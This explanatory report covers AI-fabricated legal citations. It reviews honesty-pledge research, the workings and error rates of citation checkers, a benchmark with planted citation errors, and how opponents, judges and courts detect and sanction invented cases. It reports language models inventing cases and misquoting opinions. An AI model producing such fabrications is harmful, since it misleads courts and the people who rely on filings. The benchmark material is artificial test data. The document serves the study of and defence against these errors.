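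The same researchers, joined by Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, later ran six new studies, including a direct replication of the laboratory experiment with more than 1,200 people, and found that the position of the signature made no difference. They published the results in 2020 as *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had implausibly different mileage before the original experiment began. In August 2021 the research-integrity blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. Two years later the bloggers reported signs of tampering in the laboratory data as well.

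These studies mostly compared different positions for a signature, so their failure does not show that pledges are useless. The best evidence on pledges themselves comes from *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2025), by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues. In the study, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income for tax. Some players first took one of 21 honesty oaths, and the others took none. Ten oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best of them nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect, and experts asked in advance could not predict which oaths would work best.

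That result may not apply to court certificates. The players took an unfamiliar oath once, moments before deciding whether to cheat, while a litigator signs certificates every week and a firm can paste the same one into every template. LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief under penalty of perjury without looking at any of the cases it cited. The players also knew their true income, so the oath only had to stop them lying about it. Most filers of invented cases say they believed the cases were real, and an appeal to their honesty won't correct a mistake they haven't noticed. A certificate is more likely to work if it makes filers ask themselves whether they checked the cases. Even if it worked as well as the best oath and halved the number of filers who skip the check, the share of unchecked briefs in the earlier inspection game would fall only from 40% to 20%. That estimate doesn't account for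 inspectors noticing the improvement and looking less often.

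## How citation-checking software works and how well

A filer who must certify that every cited case exists can use a citation checker for much of the searching. This is a program that compares a document's citations with a database of decisions. The simplest checkers only look up whether each case is in the database. More advanced ones also search the opinion for any quoted words and assess whether it supports the filer's point.

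### From the brief to a verdict

A full check has six steps:

1. Extract the citations from the document.
2. Normalise them, so that different ways of writing the same reference match.
3. Look up each reference in the database.
4. Compare the case name in the document with the name in the database.
5. Search the opinion for any quoted words.
6. Judge whether the opinion supports the point.

Ordinary code with fixed rules can do the first five steps, although some products use a language model for extraction. The last step needs a language model or something similar, because an opinion can support a point without sharing any distinctive words with the brief.

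Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers a free service for the first three steps, documented in *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. A program sends the service a block of text, and the service finds the citations with a tool called Eyecite. Its developers analysed more than 50 million citations and collected the abbreviations for the many series of American law reports. If a brief cites the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling as "576 US 644", the service changes "US" to the standard "U.S." before searching. Some abbreviations can refer to more than one series. The "H." in "1 H. 150" could mean an Ohio, a Hawaii or a New York series, and two of these have a case at that volume and page, so the service returns both cases.

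In most lookups, the service finds a case, recognises the series but has no case at that page (as with "1 U.S. 200"), or does not recognise the series (as with "33 Umbrella 422"). An unknown series almost certainly means the citation contains an error, while a missing page could be a gap in the database.

The lookup uses only the volume, series and page, so it can succeed even when the case name is wrong. For example, a brief that researchers altered for a test cited "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338", but the case at that page is *Cinel v. Connick*. The service returns *Cinel*, and the user or another program has to compare the names to find the mismatch.

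Case names are hard to compare because lawyers abbreviate them. LawDroid CiteCheck AI, a commercial checker that searches CourtListener, accepts a name if it is at least 80% similar to the one in the database. For LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi tried it on one of his own briefs. It rejected a genuine case against the "U.S. Dep't of Justice" because the database spelled out "United States Department of Justice", making the names only 71.7% similar. Lowering the threshold would let more wrong names through. By one common measure, which doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total number in both names, "United States v. Cohen" and "United States v. Coleman" are already 91% similar.

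To check a quotation, the program needs the text of the opinion. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a brief that quoted an appeals court as requiring fault "of the sanctioned party" when the court had written "of the deponent". A plain text search would catch that misquotation, but it would also flag harmless differences, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking", unless the program allows for them.

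Judging whether a source supports the claim is the least reliable step. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested fourteen model configurations, which caught at least 93% of citations switched to an unrelated case but only 37% to 61% of wrong page numbers in court opinions.

### What the free tools can do

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes two ways to use CourtListener to check whether a cited case exists. One is a web page called Citation Lookup, where anyone can paste in a citation and go straight to the case, if CourtListener has it. The page handles one citation at a time, so if someone pastes in a whole paragraph, it looks up only the first citation.

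Programmers can use the service with Eyecite to check a whole brief. The service accepts about 50 pages of text per request and looks up as many as 250 citations. It had nearly ten million citations when *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) announced its launch, and it now has 18,119,492. It does not look up statutes, journal articles or short forms such as "id.", which refers back to the previous citation.

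The service allows 60 valid citations a minute, so a program could look up the 2,400 citations in Butler Snow's earlier filings in 40 minutes, compared with 120 hours by hand. The firm's reviewers would still have had to investigate every case the program did not find, and to read the opinions to check anything beyond whether the cases existed.

A self-represented litigant is unlikely to write a program, but Hicks also describes a free connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener. An assistant that looks up a case has less need to guess. The user still has to know about the connector and turn it on, and someone who has never heard of invented cases has no reason to look for it.

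### The Princeton test

Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems carry out the full check. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 short statements by older language models about what a case held, and checked each one by hand in Westlaw. Only 42 of the 300 were right. The 1,300 passages contain 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of those have an error.

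The researchers set aside 390 excerpts for the test. Each model worked as an agent, choosing its next action after seeing the result of the last. In up to 30 steps per excerpt, it could look up a citation in CourtListener, search CourtListener or the web, open an opinion, search the opinion's text and take notes. After each step it updated a list of what it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Opus 4.8 model with access to web search and CourtListener.

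GPT-5 had the highest recall, finding 84.4% of the errors, but its precision was only 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Code found 62.8% of the errors, with a precision of 76.1%. The search tools mattered a good deal, since GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors without them. Recall also depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Number in the full dataset | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
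|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatch | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent cases is limited evidence of how well it detects chatbots' inventions. The researchers created the test cases by combining made-up series of law reports with random numbers, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A checker can reject such a citation by consulting a list of real series, without searching for the case. Chatbots often cite real series for invented cases, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*, and a checker then has to determine whether a plausible case is invented or missing from the database. The published percentages also suggest that the test included only 31 non-existent cases. A checker that missed one such case in ten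 on average would still catch all 31 about 4% of the time.

Working back from the same percentages, GPT-5 missed 49 of 314 errors. Of those, 25 were wrong pinpoints and 22 were misrepresented content.

In 18 of the 49 misses, GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit before it had verified the citation. It hit the limit in 29.5% of the excerpts, partly because it repeated searches. In 39.7% of the excerpts, it looked up the same citation more than once, typically after a search had found nothing. Another 15 misses came from unreliable output, such as when GPT-5 gave its answer in the wrong format, stopped before checking every citation, or overlooked a passage that belonged to one.

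Wrong pinpoints are hard to catch partly because free databases often lack page numbers, which come from the commercial publishers' editions. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. In one excerpt, a brief cited pages 608–09 of the Supreme Court decision *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. GPT-5 found the quoted words in CourtListener's copy, but that copy had no page marks, and after 28 steps the model still had not determined the page number. Even a better model would have needed a copy with page numbers.

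Real briefs would probably be harder than these excerpts. The median excerpt has two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations on 193 pages. An agent that runs out of steps or stops early on a short excerpt has more chances to do so on a long brief. But current models may do better, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and both it and Opus 4.8 have successors.

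### Real cases that the database lacks

A failed lookup does not prove that a case is invented. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for 27,949 different citations from appeals briefs and did not find 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of the missing citations had Westlaw or Lexis numbers. CourtListener may hold some of those decisions without listing their commercial numbers, so a search by number would miss them.

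The test excerpts included 132 correct citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The weaker models tended to label a missing case as invented, while the stronger ones searched elsewhere first.

GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 unresolved. One it confirmed was *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision with only a Westlaw number. A web search found a federal court document that cited the same case by the same number. Such a match is good evidence that a decision is real when the brief citing it predates ChatGPT. It would be weaker evidence for a brief written today, because judges' orders have since cited invented cases, and a checker that relies on a mention in another document could accept an invented case that someone has copied.

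Claude Code often searched for the opinion by its content instead. Such a search can show that the case exists, but not that the commercial number belongs to it. To detect a borrowed Westlaw number, like the one in the *Tinch* citation, a checker has to find out which case the number belongs to.

How much a failed lookup proves depends on how many real cases the database lacks. Let *b* be the share of citations that are invented and *m* the share of real ones that are missing from the database. If every invented case is also missing, the chance that a missing case is invented is

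*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*)

If the database lacks 10% of real cases (*m*), as for the appeals briefs, and 1.23% of citations are fabricated (*b*), which is GPT-4o's best rate, a citation that isn't in the database has only an 11% chance of being fabricated. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance is 41%. If the database lacked only 1% of real cases, these chances would rise to 55% and 88%. Free databases are also more likely to lack the less famous cases that newer models cite.

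Canada comes closer to having the fuller database, because the free CanLII service is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. Failing to find a recent Canadian decision in CanLII is therefore much stronger evidence that it was invented than failing to find an American one in CourtListener. However, Liu and colleagues noted in 2026 that CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents. An open-source checker therefore cannot search it for litigants, who have to look up cases themselves.

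### How many of the flags are right

Missing cases are only one source of false alarms, and even a small rate of them can swamp the correct flags when few citations are false. Suppose a checker examines 10,000 citations, of which 100 are false. It finds 84% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False citations | 84 | 16 | 100 |
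| Sound citations | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 579 | 9,421 | 10,000 |

About 15% of the flags (84 of 579) are correct. If each flag concerned a different filer, a judge who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse almost six filers for every one who had cited a fabricated case.

The checker would still save a lot of work. Looking up only the flagged citations, at three minutes each, would take 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. About one in 590 of the unflagged citations would be false, compared with one in 100 of all the citations. But six out of seven flags would be wrong, so people might stop following them up.

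A checker's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, rises with the share of citations that are false. For citations from GPT-5.1, 54% of this checker's flags would be correct. At GPT-4o's lowest rate of false citations, 17% would be. If a quarter of the citations were false, as in LePhantomCite, the figure would be 85%. A test with many planted errors therefore overstates the precision a checker would have in ordinary use.

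No system in the Princeton test combined 84% recall with a false-alarm rate as low as 5%. If the test excerpts contained their proportional share of the dataset's citations, GPT-5 raised roughly 37 false flags for every 100 sound citations, and Claude Code roughly six. At those rates, GPT-5 would raise about 3,700 false flags and 84 correct ones on the example's 10,000 citations, so about 2% of its flags would be correct. Claude Code would raise about 600 false flags and 63 correct ones, so nearly 10% of its flags would be correct. These are rough estimates, because one citation can be flagged more than once, for instance for its page number and its quotation.

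Liu and colleagues found that more than ten of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the people who wrote the briefs, and corrected their answer key. One brief misspelled the Supreme Court case *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer", and another cited volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276. A wrong digit can lead to a different case or to none, as can a citation invented by a chatbot, so a correct flag does not show that anyone used AI.

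A checker can reduce false alarms by reporting what it found instead of a single verdict. "No such series", "a different case is at this page" and "not in this database" call for different responses. LawDroid gave Ambrogi the same message, "Citation not found in database", for cases he had made up and for real ones with only a Westlaw number. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could check either kind of citation in a few minutes. Someone without one might delete a real case, or decide that the checker is unreliable and ignore the next warning.

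### Commercial checkers

Companies now offer many citation checkers. *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's 2026 column in the ABA Journal, describes seven, some of them part of a drafting program and others separate tools. A few are free, and one, CiteSentinel, starts at $19.99 per document. Black advises lawyers to ask which case databases a tool uses. A checker that relies on CourtListener alone has CourtListener's gaps, however good its language model is.

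Several companies say they have dealt with those gaps. Clearbrief told LawNext (*Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report*, 2025) that its software matches Westlaw numbers to decisions in other commercial databases, scores how closely each sentence fits its source, and produces a report on how staff handled each warning, which the signing partner can keep on file. If the report works as described, a partner doesn't need to repeat the check to see whether anyone did it, although a careless assistant could still dismiss a correct warning.

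Thomson Reuters (2026), the owner of Westlaw, says that its CoCounsel product records every source the AI draws on and confirms that the AI read each one. A function called Verify, added in February 2026, displays each assertion in a research report beside the relevant passages so that a person can check more quickly whether they support it. The company's description does not include error rates.

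Filevine, which makes software for law firms, has published more about its results. Its checker uses CourtListener and licensed page numbers, which the Princeton agents often lacked. The company ran it on 68 federal filings by lawyers whom judges had already caught with suspect citations, and it flagged at least one citation in every filing. According to Legal Tech Monitor, the checker verified 61.8% of the 2,073 citations and flagged 38.2% for review, including 8.4% marked as severe, meaning a misdescribed holding or a wrong or non-existent case.

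Those figures do not show how accurate the checker is. It flagged about 790 citations, some only because it could not open the source. Filevine says the checker found the defects that judges had identified, but judges do not list every error in a brief. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* acknowledges that measuring missed errors would require a fully annotated dataset, which the company leaves for future work. The filings also came from lawyers already in trouble, so the results are weak evidence of how often the checker would raise false alarms in ordinary briefs.

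A cited case may be real and say what the filer claims, but a later court may have overturned it. None of the six steps covers this problem, though commercial databases can help. Lawyers check for it with a *citator*, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. Legal Tech Monitor describes a 2018 study by the librarian Paul Hellyer of 357 later decisions that at least one of three commercial citators had marked as negative. All three agreed on only 53. Hellyer judged that Shepard's, from LexisNexis, had failed in 33% of the 357, Westlaw's KeyCite in 38% and BCite in 72%. Hicks reports that the nonprofit behind CourtListener is building a free citator.

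Independent tests of commercial checkers are scarce. In June 2025, Ambrogi ran LawDroid's checker on the *Mata* brief, and it flagged all the invented cases in about 50 seconds. In his own brief, it caught the fakes he had planted but also wrongly flagged some real cases. He accepted those false alarms because he preferred a checker that erred on the side of caution. But this was one journalist's trial of two documents, and one of them was the most famous example of fabricated citations.

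In the most recent test outside a company, researchers tried a checker they had built themselves. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) introduced the open-source program, Mellea-LRC, in October 2026. It checks both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim it is cited for. The program tests a language model's output against rules written in ordinary code and asks the model again when the output breaks them. The team tried it on 26 court filings with false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no recall or precision figures.

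As of late 2026, no one seems to have compared the commercial products on the same set of briefs. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies could use LePhantomCite to audit checkers before buying them. An agency that did so would need to add excerpts the vendors had not seen, because a company can train its product on a public dataset. It would also need many more sound citations than false ones to measure how often the checker raises false alarms in ordinary work.

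## Checks by opponents, clerks and judges

Citation-checking software helps only if somebody runs it. If the filer doesn't check the citations, with software or by hand, an invented case goes to the opposing lawyers, and then to the judge's law clerk and the judge.

### Who finds the invented cases

Nobody appears to have counted how often opponents, clerks and judges each discover fabricated citations. Charlotin's database lists the court, the party that used AI, the tool, the kind of error and the penalty for each case, but not who noticed the error. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports only that opposing lawyers often point out invented cases and that judges sometimes discover them.

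Opponents flagged the invented citations in *Mata*, *Safe Choice* and *Couvrette*, while Law360 credits the court with finding them in the Delaware matter. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, one side filed a paper with invented citations and the other side's response also contained some. The court found both sets, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*. These examples can't be used to estimate what share of invented citations opponents catch, because commentators choose cases to make a point. An article about lawyers' duties to check their opponents' citations, for example, will mostly include cases in which lawyers failed to do so.

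A researcher could estimate what percentage of fabricated citations opponents catch first by reading a sample of the decisions on Charlotin's list and noting who first raised the problem. The result would probably be too low, since opponents can settle the matter without a ruling. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) recounts how Sullivan & Cromwell learned of the errors in its bankruptcy motion from the opposing firm, Boies Schiller, and then wrote to the court itself. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, 2025), a review of 520 cases from ten countries, notes that court staff, judges or opponents may raise a problem and resolve it before the hearing, so the final decision never mentions it. Other fabricated citations are never noticed.

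### What a late discovery costs

*Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, one of the two Alabama cases of March 2026, gives the best record of the time involved. After a trial over a condominium dispute, the plaintiff's lawyer filed a response with non-existent cases, wrong citations and misdescribed rulings. Judge Terry Moorer noticed discrepancies and began a review, but the defence filed its motion first. Six people working for the defence spent 218.9 hours on the lawyer's misstatements, and Moorer ordered him to pay $55,597 for that time, or about $254 an hour. According to the opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026), the court spent a similar amount of time, which would bring the total to more than 430 hours.

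At three minutes per citation, 218.9 hours is enough to look up almost 4,400 cases, so most of that time must have gone on something else. Moorer's own staff had to check citations, draft two orders to show cause and read the lawyer's several replies, none of which addressed all the court's concerns. The lawyer also came unprepared to one hearing and kept asking to postpone others. Moorer reviewed every citation and found further misstatements that the defence had missed.

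*Heimkes* is an extreme case, and the lawyer could have saved everyone most of those hours by confessing at once. But some extra work is unavoidable once a brief with fabricated citations is filed. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit had to verify each citation, according to UIC Law Library. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* reports that a California appeals court complained in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) of spending "excessive time" on a simple appeal while it looked for fabricated authority.

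### Whether opponents have to check

Judges have started to ask why the other side didn't notice fabricated citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, decided in Minneapolis in November 2025, a lawyer cited non-existent cases in a dispute over arbitration. His opponent answered the brief and argued the motion without reviewing the cases it cited. Judge Laurie Miller discovered the fabrications after the hearing, when she looked up the key cases to see whether she agreed with the parties' reading of them.

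Miller referred the first lawyer to the state's professional regulator. She called his opponent's failure "troubling" and wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". The opponent had cited nothing false, so she did not sanction him, but she reminded lawyers on both sides that answering an argument includes "a basic cite-check of the cases cited by the other side".

Federal trial judges in Texas and Mississippi have said much the same, and so have appeals courts. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) reports that a lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* (2026) had copied citations from an earlier brief without verifying them. The Seventh Circuit wrote that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors "also gives us pause", though to a lesser degree. Two months later, in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the same court found that roughly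 half the cases in a brief either did not exist or were not Seventh Circuit cases as labelled. At the hearing, it had asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed.

*Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), an appeal over a fall on a loose sidewalk brick, shows how such errors get past opposing lawyers who have read the brief. The brief cited at least three cases that appear to be fictitious and misrepresented ten others. The property owner's lawyer told the judges he had not noticed that the brief misstated a legal principle. The city's lawyer said she had read all the briefs but concentrated on the one issue that concerned her client. Each opponent had a reason to skip the parts that seemed to concern only the other.

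This criticism does not rest on a general duty to check an opponent's citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that American lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but need not investigate every filing by an opponent. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own papers are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope" (*More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*).

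The practical objection to checking an opponent's citations is cost. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) notes that many citations support side issues that nobody disputes, so a lawyer has little reason to look them up. Even with software, someone has to examine each warning, rule out typing errors and write up what is left, all at the client's expense. The article still advises lawyers who subscribe to Westlaw to run its checking tool on opponents' briefs, because judges now get annoyed at lawyers who don't.

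That advice seems sound for lawyers who have such a tool, but much less so as a duty for everyone. It would make clients who have done nothing wrong pay for checking the other side's work, and many opponents have no lawyer and no subscription. It would be easier to defend a narrower duty that requires lawyers answering an argument to open at least the cases it depends on. Miller did this, and most lawyers would do it anyway to answer the argument well.

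### Paying the finder

Courts can also make checking worthwhile by ordering the filer to pay for it. Several of the decisions that Barago collects turn on whether the lawyers asking for fees had found the errors themselves:

| Case | What the lawyers seeking fees had done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners* (Arizona, March 2026) | Identified fabrications in several filings and asked for sanctions | Fees, including for the time spent identifying them |
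| *Williams v. Honl* (Oregon, April 2026) | Identified several errors in an appeal brief | Just over $8,000 |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California, September 2025) | Apparently learned of the problem from the court | No fees; the filer paid $10,000 to the court |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (New York, April 2026) | Supported sanctions after two other defendants had exposed the cases | No fees |

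The court's refusal to award fees in *Noland* may have cost the other side a good deal of money, because the court considered the appeal frivolous, and a frivolous appeal can by itself justify a fee award.

A larger award followed from *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal case in New York. Lawyers for one defendant found false citations in a co-defendant's brief and sent its lawyer a detailed list, asking him to correct them. He did nothing, so they wrote to the judge. He then filed more AI-generated papers with false citations, and in February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. She also allowed the lawyers who had found the errors to apply for their fees. In what appears to be the same case, a judge ordered the lawyer in October to pay them nearly $39,000, remarking that he had given them the "runaround"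 when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

These awards repay an opponent for the search that finds an invented case, but not for the searches that find nothing. Suppose it costs an opponent $300 to look up the citations in a brief, and one brief in ten contains an invented case. Ten checks cost $3,000 and find one such brief. If the court repays the hours spent on that brief, the opponent recovers $300 for the search, plus the cost of complaining about the invented case, but has still spent $2,700 on the other nine searches. To cover all ten, the court would have to pay ten times what the successful search cost. Courts award reasonable fees for work on the false citations, and Barago advises lawyers to keep a clear record of their hours, so a payment that large is unlikely.

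Opponents may still benefit in other ways. In *Couvrette*, exposing the invented cases helped to get the claims dismissed for good, which must have been worth far more to the defendants than their fees. In *Support Community v. MPH International* (2025), a California federal judge let the filer resubmit its motion without the invented cases but barred it from replacing them with new authority or argument. The opponent that found them kept an advantage it would have lost if the filer had been allowed to replace them. These gains are much larger when the false citation supports an important point than when it sits in a footnote.

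A fee award is also worth little when the filer cannot pay it, and many self-represented litigants could not. If the opponent has no lawyer, there may be no legal fees to repay. Awards therefore work best when law firms represent both sides.

### When the court's own order is wrong

Once an invented case gets past the judge, it becomes part of a ruling that other people may rely on. Gultekin-Várkonyi reports that in July 2025 Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotations, misdescribed rulings, statements wrongly attributed to the defendants and a case that seems never to have existed. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi also issued an order with errors.

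Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges for an explanation. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the judges acknowledged that members of their staff had drafted the orders with AI, and said the orders had been issued without their chambers' usual review. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers likewise did not follow their firm's rules.

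Court systems have begun to write AI policies for their own staff. The policy that the Washington, D.C. courts released in July 2025 makes anyone who uses an AI tool responsible for the accuracy of the result, bars them from leaving a decision to the tool and requires them to take training. Demir notes that California requires its courts to adopt policies that deal with invented output. A policy that relies on the drafter can fail in the same way as a law firm's manual. It would be safer to have a second person open every cited case before the judge signs, and to attach copies of the cases to the draft so that the judge can see they were checked.

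Errors can also reach an order through the parties, because trial judges often sign orders that one side has drafted. In a California case over shared custody of a dog, the owner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing the former partner's request. The former partner's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited both cases, and the trial court adopted it. When her client appealed, the appeals court agreed that the trial judge had been wrong to rely on the fake cases. But it held that the client had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had put them in the draft, the ABA Journal reports.

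In *Payne v. State* (2026), in Georgia, invented cases supplied by a prosecutor ended up in a court order. Such an error is especially serious in a criminal case, where a person's liberty may depend on the order. If clerks have time to check only some documents, they should start with proposed orders, because a judge who signs one adopts a party's unchecked citations as the court's own.

### Checking filings as they arrive

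All these checks happen after the document is filed, and only if someone decides to look. Two articles in the National Law Review propose checking citations at the moment of filing. The first, from December 2025, would require a working link from every cited decision, statute or rule to an official site or a reputable legal database. A lawyer trying to link an invented case should discover that no such page exists. The second, from June 2026, would require lawyers to file a copy of every cited case. The court's electronic filing system would compare the citations with the copies and reject any document that cited a case without a matching copy.

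Links would also help opponents, clerks and judges, who could open a cited case in seconds. If links cut the inspector's cost in the earlier inspection game from $100 to $10, the share of briefs that filers leave unchecked would fall from 40% to 4%, and the share of all briefs containing an invented case would fall from 20% to 2%.

Both proposals have gaps. A link can lead to a real case with a different name, and a person or program still has to notice the mismatch. In *Mata*, ChatGPT wrote the text of six invented cases, and a filing system that accepted whatever copy the lawyer uploaded would have accepted them. This undercuts the June article's argument that an invented case has no text and so could never pass. The court's system would be safer if it fetched each case from a database itself.

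But no free database has every case. If honest briefs each cite 20 genuine cases, and each case has a 10% chance of being missing, roughly the rate Liu and colleagues found for CourtListener, the system would fail to find at least one citation in 88% of the briefs (1 − 0.9²⁰). Even with a fuller commercial database that missed only 1% of cases, the system would reject 18% of these honest briefs. A wrongful rejection on the last day for filing could deprive someone of an appeal.

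A court could avoid this by accepting the brief, sending the filer a list of the citations it could not find, and allowing a few days to supply a link or a copy from a recognised publisher for each. An honest filer with 20 citations would have to do this for two on average. Someone who had invented a case would have to withdraw it or forge a source, and the judge would know which citations to check first.

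Access to court is a harder problem. The December proposal exempts self-represented litigants unless the judge decides otherwise, which leaves out the largest group of filers in Charlotin's American entries. Without that exemption, people who cannot afford Westlaw might be unable to provide a genuine case that only Westlaw has. Liu and colleagues warn that if responsible use of AI comes to require a commercial subscription, hiring a lawyer may cost less than going without one. They would prefer free access to all case law and guidance for self-represented litigants on how to verify a citation. A court could reasonably require everyone to link to cases that are free online, and let litigants without a lawyer mark any cases they could not find.

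The December proposal also excuses any lawyer who certifies in good faith that a case is not reasonably available in electronic form. Schwartz could have certified this, since he said he thought the missing cases in *Mata* might be unpublished.

A 2020 order already requires lawyers in New York's Commercial Division, the state courts that handle large business disputes, to link to other documents in the same court file. It also lets judges require links to decisions and statutes, and encourages lawyers to add them when the judge has not. So the technology works, at least for well-funded litigants. Nobody appears to have compared the number of invented cases cited there with the number in courts without links. Courts also ask for copies of decisions they suspect are fabricated, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Whiting*, but by then someone has already searched for them. No court appears to screen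 every filing automatically and reject those with a citation it cannot find.

### Invented references in science

Scientific publishers face the same problem but have no opposing party to check citations. Many, if not most, academics who have reviewed manuscripts in recent years have probably come across invented references, according to Social Science Space. That is a guess rather than a survey result, but Yin's audit of scientific papers supports it.

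Like a court that screens filings on arrival, journals and preprint sites, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, already control which papers they accept. Yet most of the invented references in Yin's audit got past them, perhaps because such references are harder for them to detect than for courts. Case citations in most countries point to a limited number of official or commercial series, while a scientific paper can cite book chapters, conference talks or web pages, and no single database covers them all. Social Science Space reports that early attempts to detect invented references automatically have not gone well.

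A conference or journal can reject a paper with invented references or refuse the author's next submission, but it cannot make the author pay the reviewer for the hours spent searching for those references.

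## Sanctions, rules and software compared

Each of these remedies tries to change the same decision. On the earlier formula, checking pays when its cost *c* is less than *p* × *d* × *S* (the chance of a fabricated citation, the chance of detection and the filer's loss). Each remedy works mainly on one of these terms:

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | When it acts | Who pays | How it usually fails |
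|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Raise *S* | After someone finds the invented case | The filer, sometimes the client, and the finder if the court awards no fees | Nobody notices, or the filer did not know the risk |
| Disclosure rule | Raises *d*, if anyone looks harder at declared filings | At filing | Filers who admit to using AI | Filers do not declare |
| Certification rule | Raises *S* and makes fault easier to prove | At filing | Every filer it covers, in time | Filers sign without looking |
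| Citation checker run by the filer | Lowers *c* | Before filing | The filer | Filers do not run it, or its database lacks real cases |
| Screening of every filing by the court | Raises *d* | At filing, before a judge reads the brief | The court, and filers who have to answer wrong flags | Staff stop following up the flags |

The timing matters because a fine cannot undo some of the harm. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia woman asked a court to reopen her divorce. The trial judge refused, in an order that her husband's lawyer had drafted and that relied on non-existent cases. The appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500, as Rodriguez recounts, but she had already lost in the trial court.

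Fabricated citations can also harm the filer's own client. The Second Circuit had never decided whether a bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention's time limit, so Mata's lawyers could have made a respectable argument from real cases. Some penalties also fall on the client by design. Henderson reports that from the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit can treat the affected issue as waived or dismiss the appeal if a filer breaches its new rule.

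Filers who make honest mistakes fare best under screening. A filer who types volume 216 instead of 276 gets a query and corrects the number. Under Florida's rule, the same filer has made a false statement to the court, though a judge would be unlikely to punish it. *Reasonable or Overreach* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025), by a retired judge and a law professor, argues that courts should distinguish reckless misconduct from honest mistakes, and asks whether harsh sanctions are justified when the substantive harm is typically minimal. The substantive harm is minimal in most cases where fabricated citations are discovered before a ruling, but the hours an opponent spends searching for them are also a harm, even when the filer meant well.

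Most existing remedies suit self-represented litigants poorly. Liu and colleagues argue that courts did not design sanctions or disclosure rules for them. They fear that if penalties keep rising and these litigants still have no reliable way to check a citation, many will stop using AI altogether while law firms continue to use it. Judged only by the number of invented cases, that outcome would look like a success.

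### The case for each remedy

Sanctions place no burden on careful filers, whereas a rule or a screening system takes a little time from everyone. Rodriguez argues that sanctions also set a standard for other lawyers, and that fee awards give opponents a reason to expose invented cases. In a 2005 survey he cites, 55% of federal trial judges thought Rule 11 should both deter misconduct and compensate the people it harms.

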